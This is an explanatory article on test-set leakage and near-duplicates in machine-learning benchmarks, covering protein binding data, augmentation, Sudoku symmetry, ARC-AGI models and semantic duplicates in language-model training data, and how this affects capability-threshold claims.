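This table gives the error on CASF-2016 in pK units. The lookup programs average the affinities of the five most similar training items. GEMS is Graber and colleagues' neural network.

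| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup by complex** | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| **Lookup by ligand alone** | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| **Pafnucy** | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| **GEMS** | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| **GEMS without the protein** | 1.424 | 1.572 |

The published model Pafnucy had the lowest error before filtering. After filtering, its typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30. GenScore, another published model, lost much less accuracy and had an error of 1.362 after filtering. Graber and colleagues could retrain only these two models because the other leading ones lacked usable training code, instructions or data, so the results are weak evidence about published models in general.

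The filter may also exaggerate the effect of leakage because it depends on the labels. It keeps a training complex that closely resembles a test complex if their affinities differ by more than one unit. Graber and colleagues keep these complexes because they show how a small structural change can alter binding. But a program that copies affinities from similar complexes is then left with misleading ones, so it may do worse than it would on a test set with no similar complexes in training.

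The best evidence comes from scoring the related and unrelated test complexes separately. On the 144 test complexes that never had a close relative in PDBbind, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on the full database and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit. Because squared errors average across groups, we can calculate that its error on the other 141 rose from about 0.88 to about 1.24. Filtering therefore made predictions worse only for complexes that had close relatives in the full database, a pattern that a smaller training set can't explain.

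As with the hand grasps, the right split depends on the intended use. CleanSplit allows the same protein in training and test if the ligands are different enough. That suits a chemist looking for new ligands for a well-studied protein, but it doesn't test predictions for a new protein. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) is an earlier reorganization of the database, and *HonestAffinity* (2026) describes its three test sets as increasingly strict. *HonestAffinity* also reports that the correlation between predicted and measured affinities fell by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models on this benchmark.

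### Why removing duplicates can change so little

Rearranging the clean-accuracy formula gives the inflation of a score:

A − a_clean = L × (a_leaked − a_clean)

Leakage inflates a test score only slightly if few items leak or if the model does almost as well on clean items as on leaked ones. More than a third of the PowerCons test set leaks, but MiniRocket scores 99.1% on the rest, so the leaked items can raise its overall score by at most 0.3 points.

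A classifier can also rely heavily on near-duplicates even when removing them barely changes its accuracy. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because they closely resembled training images. The accuracy of one simple classifier fell from 82.9% to 82.0%. The drop would have been only 1.1 points if the classifier had gotten every removed image right. These figures imply that it got about 97% of them right.

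Rankings change little when all models benefit equally from the duplicates. In the CIFAR experiment, the only two networks that swapped places had been 0.01 points apart. Barz and Denzler point out that all six networks were large enough to memorize the whole training set. They suggest that the duplicates may have put smaller models at a disadvantage, and perhaps kept some good ones from being published.

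Duplicates don't always help models equally. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) found that, among models that learn to rate image captions as people would, duplicates inflated the scores of Pearl but not of DENEB. Training without the duplicates lowered scores by about one point even on images that had none, and the paper subtracts this general drop before estimating the inflation.

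The brain scans gave the most surprising result. Removing the 460 leaked images, 28.8% of the test set, left the best network's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the classes) at 0.950 and raised the average over nine networks by 0.9 points. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the copies may be no easier than the other images, that the networks may not have trained long enough to memorize them, or that the task may be easy enough without memorization. They tested the first explanation with two models that had never trained on these scans, but the results were inconclusive because one model did better on the copies and the other did worse.

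Leakage also affected the remaining test images. Vangala and colleagues could match 201 of the original 1,600 test images to a patient, and 192 of these had another scan of the same patient in the training set. Keeping all of a patient's scans in the same split would fix this, but not another problem they found. A program that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, could tell scans with tumours from scans without them with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The tumour-free scans came from a different collection, so a network could also score well by recognizing a scan's source.

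## Augmented copies and puzzles with many symmetries

Augmentation deliberately produces near-duplicates. It is standard and useful, but it causes leakage if the developer augments the data before splitting it.

### Augmenting before the split

Suppose a developer has 100 images and makes all eight versions of each (four rotations, each with its mirror image). A random 80/20 split of the resulting 800 files puts 640 in training and 160 in the test set. Each image's eight versions form an orbit, so practically every test file has another version of the same image in training.

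| | Augment, then split | Split, then augment |
|---|---|---|
| **Training files** | 640 | 640 |
| **Original images in training** | 100 | 80 |
| **Test files** | 160 | 20 |
| **Original images in the test set** | about 83 | 20 |
| **Test files with a version in training** | practically all | 0 |

Unlike most kinds of leakage, this one almost never leaves the developer any clean items to score separately, because only about one split in 4,500 puts all eight versions of even one image in the test set. The score is therefore inflated by the whole gap between accuracy on copies and accuracy on new images. For example, a network that gets 99% of copies and 70% of new images right would score 99%. The network is also likely to exploit the leak, since training on several versions of each image teaches it that rotating or mirroring an image doesn't change the label.

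Splitting before augmenting gives the developer just as many training files, none of which is an augmented version of a test image. The developer can also make eight versions of each test image and average the network's predictions over them. Those 160 files still contain only 20 independent images, so the error bars should reflect 20 images. In cross-validation, where each part of the data is used once as the test set, the developer has to augment the training part separately each time. The developer also has to split first when copying items from a rare class to balance a dataset. However, splitting first doesn't prevent leakage from duplicates already among the 100 originals.

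Augmenting only the training set can greatly improve a model without any leakage. In *sudoku-dit-extreme-1k*, the developer tchauffi describes training a small network on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. Without augmentation, the network memorized them and solved only 0.1% of the test puzzles. With augmentation, it solved 22.7% on the first try.

### Sudoku's trillion versions of one puzzle

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid with some digits filled in. The solver completes it so that every row, column and 3-by-3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Three rows that run through the same blocks form a band, and three such columns form a stack. Pereira (2026), in *Counting, Symmetries and Equivalence Classes of Sudoku Grids*, lists the transformations that always turn one valid grid into another:

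| Transformation | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| **Relabel the nine digits** | 9! = 362,880 |
| **Reorder the three bands** | 6 |
| **Reorder the three stacks** | 6 |
| **Reorder the rows within each band** | 6³ = 216 |
| **Reorder the columns within each stack** | 6³ = 216 |
| **Reflect the grid across its main diagonal, or don't** | 2 |

Rotations and other reflections are combinations of these. Multiplying the numbers gives a group of 1,218,998,108,160 transformations.

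There are 6,670,903,752,021,072,936,960 completed Sudoku grids (about 6.67 × 10²¹), of which 5,472,730,538 are distinct up to symmetry. Dividing the first number by the size of the symmetry group gives about 5,472,448,000. This is slightly too low because grids that some transformations leave unchanged have smaller orbits, as 1+1 does under the swap. Such grids are rare, so the average orbit is only 0.005% smaller than the group.

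A large set of grids can contain little variety. The 4-by-4 version of Sudoku has 288 completed boards, but they fall into just two orbits, one of 96 boards and one of 192 (Arnold, Field and colleagues, 2011, *Minimal Complete Shidoku Symmetry Groups*). A training set with one board from each orbit therefore determines all the others.

The transformations also apply to unsolved puzzles. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2013), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, show that transforming a proper puzzle gives another proper puzzle, whose solution is the original solution under the same transformation. Because of this equivariance, anyone who has solved one puzzle can write down the solutions of about 1.2 trillion others.

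### Why string matching fails

Comparing puzzles as strings of digits misses equivalent ones, just as a search for "2+4" misses "4+2". For example, here is one of the 4-by-4 boards, written row by row:

1234 / 3412 / 2143 / 4321

Swapping the first two rows, and then replacing 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 1, gives:

4123 / 2341 / 3214 / 1432

The two boards are equivalent but differ in all 16 cells, so even a search that tolerates many differences would miss the match. In a 9-by-9 puzzle, relabelling can change every clue, and reordering rows and columns moves the clues to other cells. A comparison can find these matches if it first converts each puzzle to a canonical form, usually the version that gives the smallest 81-digit number, as SudokuWiki's *Sudoku Min-Lex* explains.

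### Whether the Sudoku-Extreme test set is clean

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network called HRM and a Sudoku benchmark called Sudoku-Extreme. The benchmark has more than four million puzzles from several existing collections. The main experiments train on 1,000 of them, and later work tests on 422,786.

A random split of the collections combined in Sudoku-Extreme could easily have leaked, because people who collect puzzles often find the same ones. Sudoku-Extreme includes puzzles with 17 clues, the smallest possible number, and McGuire and colleagues describe a list of such puzzles maintained by the mathematician Gordon Royle. One correspondent sent Royle 700 puzzles, of which only 33 were new. If the solutions in Sudoku-Extreme were random draws from all possible grids, of which 5.5 billion are different up to symmetry, we would expect only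 about 0.08 pairs of a training puzzle and a test puzzle with equivalent solutions.

Wang and colleagues state that they prevented this by using a 90/10 split in which no test puzzle is an equivalent transformation of a training puzzle, and by adding transformed copies only to the training set. They released the two sets already separated, so the evidence for the separation is their own statement. Anyone could check it by comparing the canonical forms of the puzzles in both sets.

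The separation applies to puzzles, not their solutions. Two puzzles with different clues can have the same completed grid even if neither is a version of the other. The 49,151 puzzles on Royle's list have only 46,294 different solutions up to symmetry, and one grid is the solution of 29 puzzles, so roughly 6% to 12% of the puzzles share a solution with another. A program could store the training solutions and search for a transformed version of one that fits a test puzzle's clues. A neural network is unlikely to learn such a search, so the shared solutions probably have little effect on the published scores.

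### Training on the examples of the test tasks

Wang and colleagues also tested HRM on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each task has demonstration pairs, usually two or three, in which an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver then has two attempts to produce the output for a new input. Rules differ from task to task, so the benchmark is meant to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule.

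Rotating, mirroring or recolouring every grid in a task gives another valid task. With eight orientations and ten colours, a task has up to 29 million versions. The rule may change too. If shapes fall to the bottom in the original task, for example, they move to the left after a clockwise quarter turn. A developer therefore has to transform every pair in a task the same way.

HRM has 27 million parameters and refines its answer over several passes. Wang and colleagues trained it on data from 960 tasks: 400 ARC-AGI training tasks, 160 tasks from a related benchmark, ConceptARC, and the 400 public evaluation tasks on which they then tested it. They trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, with up to 1,000 augmented versions of each task, but not on the test outputs.

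The accounts differ on the test inputs. Wang and colleagues list the demonstration pairs "along with test inputs" in their starting data. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, reuse that data pipeline but state that training does not include the test inputs. The difference is probably minor, because this kind of training needs a target output for each input.

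Most systems receive a task's demonstration pairs together with the test input. HRM receives only the test input and an identifier for one augmented version of one task. During training, the network learns a list of numbers for each identifier, and it must use these numbers to determine which rule to apply. At test time, HRM solves 1,000 transformed versions of the test input, reverses each transformation, and submits the two most common answers. It scored 40.3%.

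This is not symmetry leakage, because no known transformation turns a demonstration pair into the test output. The solver must first find the rule, and finding it is the purpose of the benchmark. The benchmark gives the demonstration pairs to every solver, but HRM is unusual in using them to change its parameters.

### Hidden tasks, identifiers and votes

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, scored HRM on tasks that are not available online and retrained it with parts of the method removed, as described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), using a trained copy that ARC Prize had published. TRM is a simplified successor to HRM with 7 million parameters.

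| Model | Tasks | Condition | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HRM** | ARC-AGI-1, public | Full method | 2 | 41% |
| **HRM** | ARC-AGI-1, public | No training on the other 560 tasks | 2 | 31% |
| **HRM** | ARC-AGI-1, hidden | Full method | 2 | 32% |
| **HRM** | ARC-AGI-2, hidden | Full method | 2 | 2% |
| **TRM** | ARC-AGI-1, public | Vote over 1,000 versions | 1 | 40.00% |
| **TRM** | ARC-AGI-1, public | One version, no vote | 1 | 29.25% |
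| **TRM** | ARC-AGI-1, public | Blank or random identifier, with vote | 1 | 0.00% |

HRM scored nine points lower on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks than on the public ones. ARC Prize considers this the high end of normal variation, since nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty, and says that overfitting to the public tasks could have reduced the score to 10% or less. The hidden set also has only 100 tasks, so the standard error of its score alone is almost five points. ARC Prize does not regard a score of 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, as meaningful progress.

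The hidden score is good evidence that HRM had not simply memorized public answers. It does not show that an already trained HRM can solve new tasks, because the hidden test used the same method as the public one. The hidden test run included training, which is why 100 tasks took more than nine hours and cost $148.50. HRM can't attempt a task whose identifier was absent from training.

The 31% comes from a version trained only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. This is about three quarters of the original score, so most of HRM's performance came from learning the test tasks from their own examples rather than from skills learned on other tasks. Some transfer could still occur among the 400 evaluation tasks. A stricter experiment would train a separate network for each task. ARC Prize did not have time to run it, but guessed that the score would be close to the 21% of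 an earlier system that works this way.

HRM also needed far fewer augmented copies than Wang and colleagues used. It came close to its maximum score with 300 copies per task instead of 1,000, and was within 4% of it with 30. The copies mattered more in training than in voting. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's architecture with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five points. The training method therefore seems to explain more of the result than the architecture does.

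Voting added 10.75 points to TRM's score. This is a legitimate use of symmetry because it requires no test outputs, but the headline score comes from 1,000 runs of the network per test input.

The score of zero with blank and random identifiers is less damaging than it sounds, because without the right identifier TRM gets an input grid and no information about the rule. A person given the test input without the demonstration pairs could not solve the task either. The result shows that the network depends on what it has stored for each task, as the method requires.

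Roye-Azar and colleagues write that evaluation identifiers do not overlap with training identifiers, but this is hard to reconcile with their own result. If the evaluation identifiers had been absent from training, they would carry no information about the tasks, and the right identifier should work no better than a random one. Shakhvalieva and colleagues instead describe a protocol in which training includes the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, and the identifier is the only link between those pairs and the test input. That account fits the drop from 40% to zero.

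### Two ways to read the ARC-AGI scores

On a favourable reading, HRM and TRM follow a disclosed protocol in which they learn each task from its own examples. Learning a rule from two or three pairs is difficult, and doing so for a third of the hidden tasks is an achievement for a small network. ARC Prize takes this view, saying that the protocol involves no data leakage and that the score on the hidden tasks is impressive for such a small model.

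On a less favourable reading, the result is weaker than "solves unseen tasks" suggests, because the network had already trained on up to 1,000 versions of each task and only the test inputs were new. Users would have to train HRM again for every new set of tasks, which readers may not realise when they see that it needed only about 1,000 training examples.

Both readings are accurate, but they correspond to different claims. The scores support the claim that this training method can extract many ARC-AGI rules from a few examples, but not that the trained network can infer rules in general, because the protocol never tests a trained network on a task it hasn't trained on.

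The distinction matters most when comparing HRM with language models. Wang and colleagues report 40.3% for HRM, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Those language models read the demonstration pairs in a prompt and did not train on them for the test. Their scores, taken from the official leaderboard, also presumably come from the hidden tasks, which ARC Prize uses to verify such models. HRM scores 32% on the hidden tasks, slightly below o3-mini-high, though the gap is too small to mean much with 100 tasks.

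Comparisons among models that share the protocol are fairer. With two attempts, a 13.6-million-parameter network from Shakhvalieva and colleagues scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1, TRM scored 44.6%, and HRM scored 40.3%. A network without the repeated passes scored 33.5% under the same protocol.

### Building the symmetry into the network

HRM and TRM have to learn that colours are interchangeable with one another, as are digits, by training on augmented copies. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) introduces SE-RRM, a network with this symmetry built into its design.

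HRM and TRM give each symbol its own learned code, so a 3 and a 7 look unrelated to the network. SE-RRM instead uses a table with one entry for every combination of a cell and a symbol. If a cell contains a 3, the entry for that cell and 3 gets a learned code that means "present", and the cell's entries for the other digits get zeros. The code is the same for every digit. The network then alternates between two steps, one that compares cells and one that compares symbols, and both steps treat all symbols alike. If *ρ* is any relabelling of the symbols and *f* is the network, it follows that:

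*f*(*ρX*) = *ρf*(*X*)

In SE-RRM, relabelling the symbols in the puzzle *X* relabels the answer in the same way and changes nothing else. This property requires extra computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols. SE-RRM partly offsets this by having only 2 million parameters.

On ARC-AGI, SE-RRM replaces up to 1,000 augmented copies per task with the eight rotations and reflections. It scored 45.3% on ARC-AGI-1, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 50%, so its performance is about the same as TRM's. Colours are not always interchangeable within a task. For example, the rule may be to turn grey cells red. Freinschlag and colleagues therefore allow training to give each task identifier different numbers for different colours. SE-RRM also trains on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, so its score can be interpreted in the same two ways as HRM's.

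The gain was larger on Sudoku. The table gives the share of puzzles solved completely after training on 1,000 9-by-9 puzzles, with 1,000 augmented copies of each.

| Model | 9-by-9 | 4-by-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **HRM** | 63.5% | 0% |
| **TRM** | 71.9% | 0% |
| **SE-RRM** | 93.7% | 95.5% |

Another version of TRM reached 87.4% on 9-by-9 puzzles, but it works only for grids of one size. Freinschlag and colleagues write that none of the compared models used extensive digit permutations as augmentation on Sudoku, but Wang and colleagues report permuting the digits for HRM. The comparison is therefore between a built-in symmetry and one the other networks had to learn from a sample of relabelled copies.

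The 4-by-4 result is the best evidence that SE-RRM learned something general about Sudoku, because no transformation in the group turns a 9-by-9 puzzle into a 4-by-4 one. But its confidence interval of 92% to 97% is probably too narrow, because the 288 test puzzles, apparently one for each completed board, come from only two orbits of boards. On larger grids, SE-RRM solved no puzzles completely, but it filled in 52% of the empty cells correctly at 16-by-16 and 31% at 25-by-25, well above chance. HRM and TRM can't run on these sizes because they have no codes for the additional symbols.

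A built-in symmetry also makes a network more sensitive to leakage. An ordinary network may fail on a relabelled copy of a training puzzle, but SE-RRM must solve the copy if it solves the original. A test set with relabelled copies would therefore favour SE-RRM over HRM and TRM even if SE-RRM were no better at solving new puzzles. Its lead on 9-by-9 Sudoku depends partly on whether Wang and colleagues separated the training and test puzzles as they state.

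## Reworded test items and inflated capability scores

A program can find equivalent Sudoku puzzles by comparing their canonical forms, but programming problems and questions in ordinary language have no canonical form, so nobody can calculate whether two of them pose the same problem. Language models also train on so much text that many test problems appear in it as semantic duplicates, which are the same problems in different words.

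### Why searching for shared words misses them

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, includes a task that asks for the volume of a sphere. Its reference solution contains this line:

`volume = (4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r`

Spiesberger and colleagues found the following line in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish what it trained on. It comes from a program in C:

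`return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);`

A model that has learned the C version only has to translate it. That version makes every volume a quarter too small, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but it still contains the formula.

Developers usually look for leaked test items by searching the training text for long runs of words or characters that also appear in the test. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The longest run the two lines above share is nine characters. Searching for shorter runs would catch more copies but would also flag unrelated items. Even long runs can produce false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two algebra questions that concern different theorems but list the same answer options.

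Yang and colleagues also measured how much a model can gain from copies that pass such a filter. They had a language model reword test items until the filter no longer recognized them, and trained other models on the reworded items. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CodeLlama 13B's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. When CodeLlama was trained on copies in C instead of Python, it reached only 48.2%.

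These models trained on a copy of every test item, making 16 passes through the data for MMLU, so their gains are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what happens in practice. In the Hubble experiments, mixing reworded MMLU questions into ordinary training text did not raise models above chance on the original questions. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also made large gains and the larger Hubble model has 8 billion parameters. Concentrated repetition is a more likely explanation.

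Unplanted copies also provide evidence. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched training code for the benchmarks' solutions with a plagiarism detector and ordinary text matching. They found a perfect match for 20.8% of the MBPP test questions in StarCoderBase's training data. The model scored 41.6% on the whole test and 33.8% without those questions, which implies about 71% on the matched ones. Models trained on other data generally did worse on the matched questions than on the rest, so the matched questions were probably not just easier.

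### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% random sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in total. They first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists *u* and *v* measures how closely they point in the same direction:

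similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each test item, the team kept the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. From these, they took either the 100 closest or 100 at random.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, then judged each pair. It counted the training item as a duplicate if that item posed the same task as the test item, posed a more general task that includes it, or supplied the key idea for solving it. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, reviewed the pairs that Flash had accepted. Checking the pairs was necessary because even above a similarity of 0.8, 15% to 40% of them were not duplicates.

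The team also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. The judge correctly identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training item was a more general problem, it missed 16.5% of the pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category as duplicates.

By this method, every MBPP task and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems have at least one semantic duplicate in the data searched. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates and the search covered only part of the data. But each test item also has 100 chances to get a false match, so if a judge wrongly accepted just 1% of unrelated pairs, 63% of the test items without a duplicate would appear to have one. Gemini 3 Pro's review should have removed many false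 matches, but the hand-labelled figures don't measure its effect.

Looking only at the closest match avoids most of this problem. That match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP tasks but only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is therefore secure, while the CodeForces figure depends more on the judge.

### What counts as the same problem

Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 1,150 of the CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of the MBPP pairs by the way in which the training item duplicates the test item:

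| Training item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| **Almost word for word** | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| **Reworded in the same language** | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| **In another programming language** | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| **In another natural language** | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| **Asks for the logical opposite** | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| **More general problem** | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| **Different problem, same algorithm** | 63.2% | 42.9% |

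Only about a quarter of the CodeForces duplicates are copies or rewordings in the ordinary sense. Most are different problems that are solved the same way.

One MBPP task shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a leak. It asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string of digits. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, and a standard algorithm solves both. But recognizing that the algorithm applies is much of what a programming test is meant to measure. Treating such pairs as leaks is a little like treating the shifts in an addition table as leaks, when a program that can use those shifts has already learned a good part of addition.

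Searches for shared words miss nearly all of these pairs. The best single filter, GPT-4's 50-character rule, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These percentages may somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and any copies removed then were not counted.

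That filtering had also missed some exact copies. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, which was less than its rise from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies.

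### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. For comparison, they also trained it on exact copies.

The researchers made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. They used only the 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. A language model had written each mystery from a tree of facts, so the researchers had a model write new stories from the same trees. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote new Python solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for the training items.

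Each benchmark also had a control, a related benchmark not used in training. A gain on the benchmark but not on its control would suggest that the model had learned something specific to that benchmark. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR, exact copies** | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
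| **MuSR, retold stories** | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| **ZebraLogic, exact copies** | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| **ZebraLogic, reworded** | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| **ZebraLogic, all three changes** | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| **MBPP, exact copies** | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| **MBPP, reworded with new solutions** | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model gained as much on stories without a duplicate in training as on stories with one. The clean-accuracy formula would therefore give an inflation of zero, even though the score rose by 20 points. The model probably learned how the benchmark constructs its mysteries, or how Opus 4.5 reasons about them, rather than the answers to particular test items. Accuracy after training was four to five points lower when the reasoning in the training data came from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini.

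Practice on the format seems to explain the MuSR gains better than duplication does. For the unseen half of the items, the training stories were other mysteries from the same source, and they helped as much as duplicates did. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication causes the gains, because training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates changed the MuSR score by less than three points. But Olmo's data contain nothing resembling a MuSR story, so those texts gave the model no practice with such mysteries.

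ZebraLogic gave almost the opposite result. Exact copies raised the score, rewording made little difference, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the test. The training itself may also hurt performance, since training on similar texts that weren't duplicates lowered accuracy by 14 points. The "unseen" half was also not really unseen, because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark.

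The 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP tasks is uncertain. Its standard error is about 4.8 points if we treat the scores before and after training as independent, though comparing results task by task might give a smaller one. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval, the control, has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so the evidence of improvement is stronger for HumanEval than for the unseen half of MBPP. The training solutions used varied approaches and had a comment above each line, which may have taught the model something about Python in general.

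### Training with a realistic share of duplicates

Because duplicates make up only part of a real training set, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common they are. On MBPP, about 40% of the texts sampled from the 0.1% most similar to a given test item were duplicates of it, which implies about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001).

They applied this rate to MuSR. In the first run, they trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In the second, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 seen stories. In the third, they used exact copies instead. The table gives accuracy on the 125 unseen stories after five and ten passes through the data.

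| Model | Passes | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3 7B** | 5 | 57.4% | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| **Olmo 3 7B** | 10 | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 5 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 10 | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| **Qwen3.5 9B** | 5 | 56.4% | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| **Qwen3.5 9B** | 10 | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

After ten passes, training with semantic duplicates had raised accuracy on unseen stories by 10 to 11 points relative to clean training. For Olmo 3, much of the gap comes from the clean model getting worse. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the clean model lost 6.4 points, while the model trained with duplicates gained 5.9. Comparing the better checkpoint of each model reduces the gap from 11.4 points to 5.0. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing, because their clean versions improved over the same period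 and still finished well behind the versions trained with duplicates.

The rate is less realistic than it sounds. It comes from simple programming tasks, which are common on the web, while Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The estimate would also imply about 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP task among the roughly 350 million texts searched, whereas an appendix to the paper mentions "tens to one hundred". That figure may include only confirmed duplicates, but the gap is very large. Because all 125 seen stories have duplicates at once, one training example in twenty is a MuSR mystery, which is a lot of practice on one narrow type of problem that the clean runs did not get.

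### Shallow generalization, or useful coverage?

Spiesberger and colleagues call generalization shallow when training on duplicates of some items helps with the rest of the benchmark but not with related benchmarks. They have good evidence on MuSR that this training helps with the rest of the benchmark, but their evidence that it doesn't help with related benchmarks is weak because it depends on the controls.

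Before training, Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR. Guessing gives about 24%, so a test this hard might not show a moderate improvement in reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, so better puzzle-solving might not show up there either. Of the controls, HumanEval most closely matches its benchmark, and it is the one on which scores improved. In the realistic-rate runs, the duplicates also modestly raised Qwen3's score on TrueDetective. Shallow generalization therefore plausibly explains the MuSR results, but it is not a general finding about semantic duplicates.

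A more basic objection is that shallow generalization may be good enough. Developers can try to cover every common task in training, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. A programmer who wants a function to flatten a list doesn't benefit from the model working out the method afresh. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this goal as valid, but reply that developers who pursue it should say openly that their test sets are no longer separate from the training data. They add that even very good coverage may not amount to handling new kinds of problems. They also warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models.

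As with the ARC-AGI scores, whether a score is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. Training on tasks like those in a benchmark makes a model more useful for those tasks, but it makes the score poor evidence of how the model handles problems that are rare or absent in training. Claims about dangerous capabilities are often about such problems.

### Consequences for capability thresholds

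AI companies define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Benchmark scores are part of the evidence that a model has reached one. OpenAI acknowledges in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a model's capabilities and distort the safety arguments based on them.

Suppose that a company's two successive models both get 90% of leaked items and 50% of clean items right, and that the company's threshold is 60%. If 10% of the test has leaked to the older model, it scores 54%. If 40% has leaked to the newer model, which trained on more text, it scores 66%. The newer model crosses the threshold, and the company appears to have made 12 points of progress, although the two models are equally good at new problems. Someone who expects the newer model to solve two thirds of new problems, based on its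 score, will find that it solves half.

A model that crosses a threshold because of leaked items can still be dangerous. If it can write a working cyberattack because it trained on a similar one, the attack is just as harmful, and a company that dismissed the score as leakage would underestimate the danger. For threats that require new discoveries, such as finding unknown software flaws, accuracy on clean items is a better measure of the danger.

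In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained that the company was abandoning the benchmark of 500 software repairs because many of its tests rejected correct solutions and every leading model the company tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. These faults can interact. For example, one test requires a parameter name that the problem never mentions, but GPT-5.2 could supply the name because it had learned it from the software's release notes.

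A more recent case involved an actual threshold. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits on the length of its attempts.

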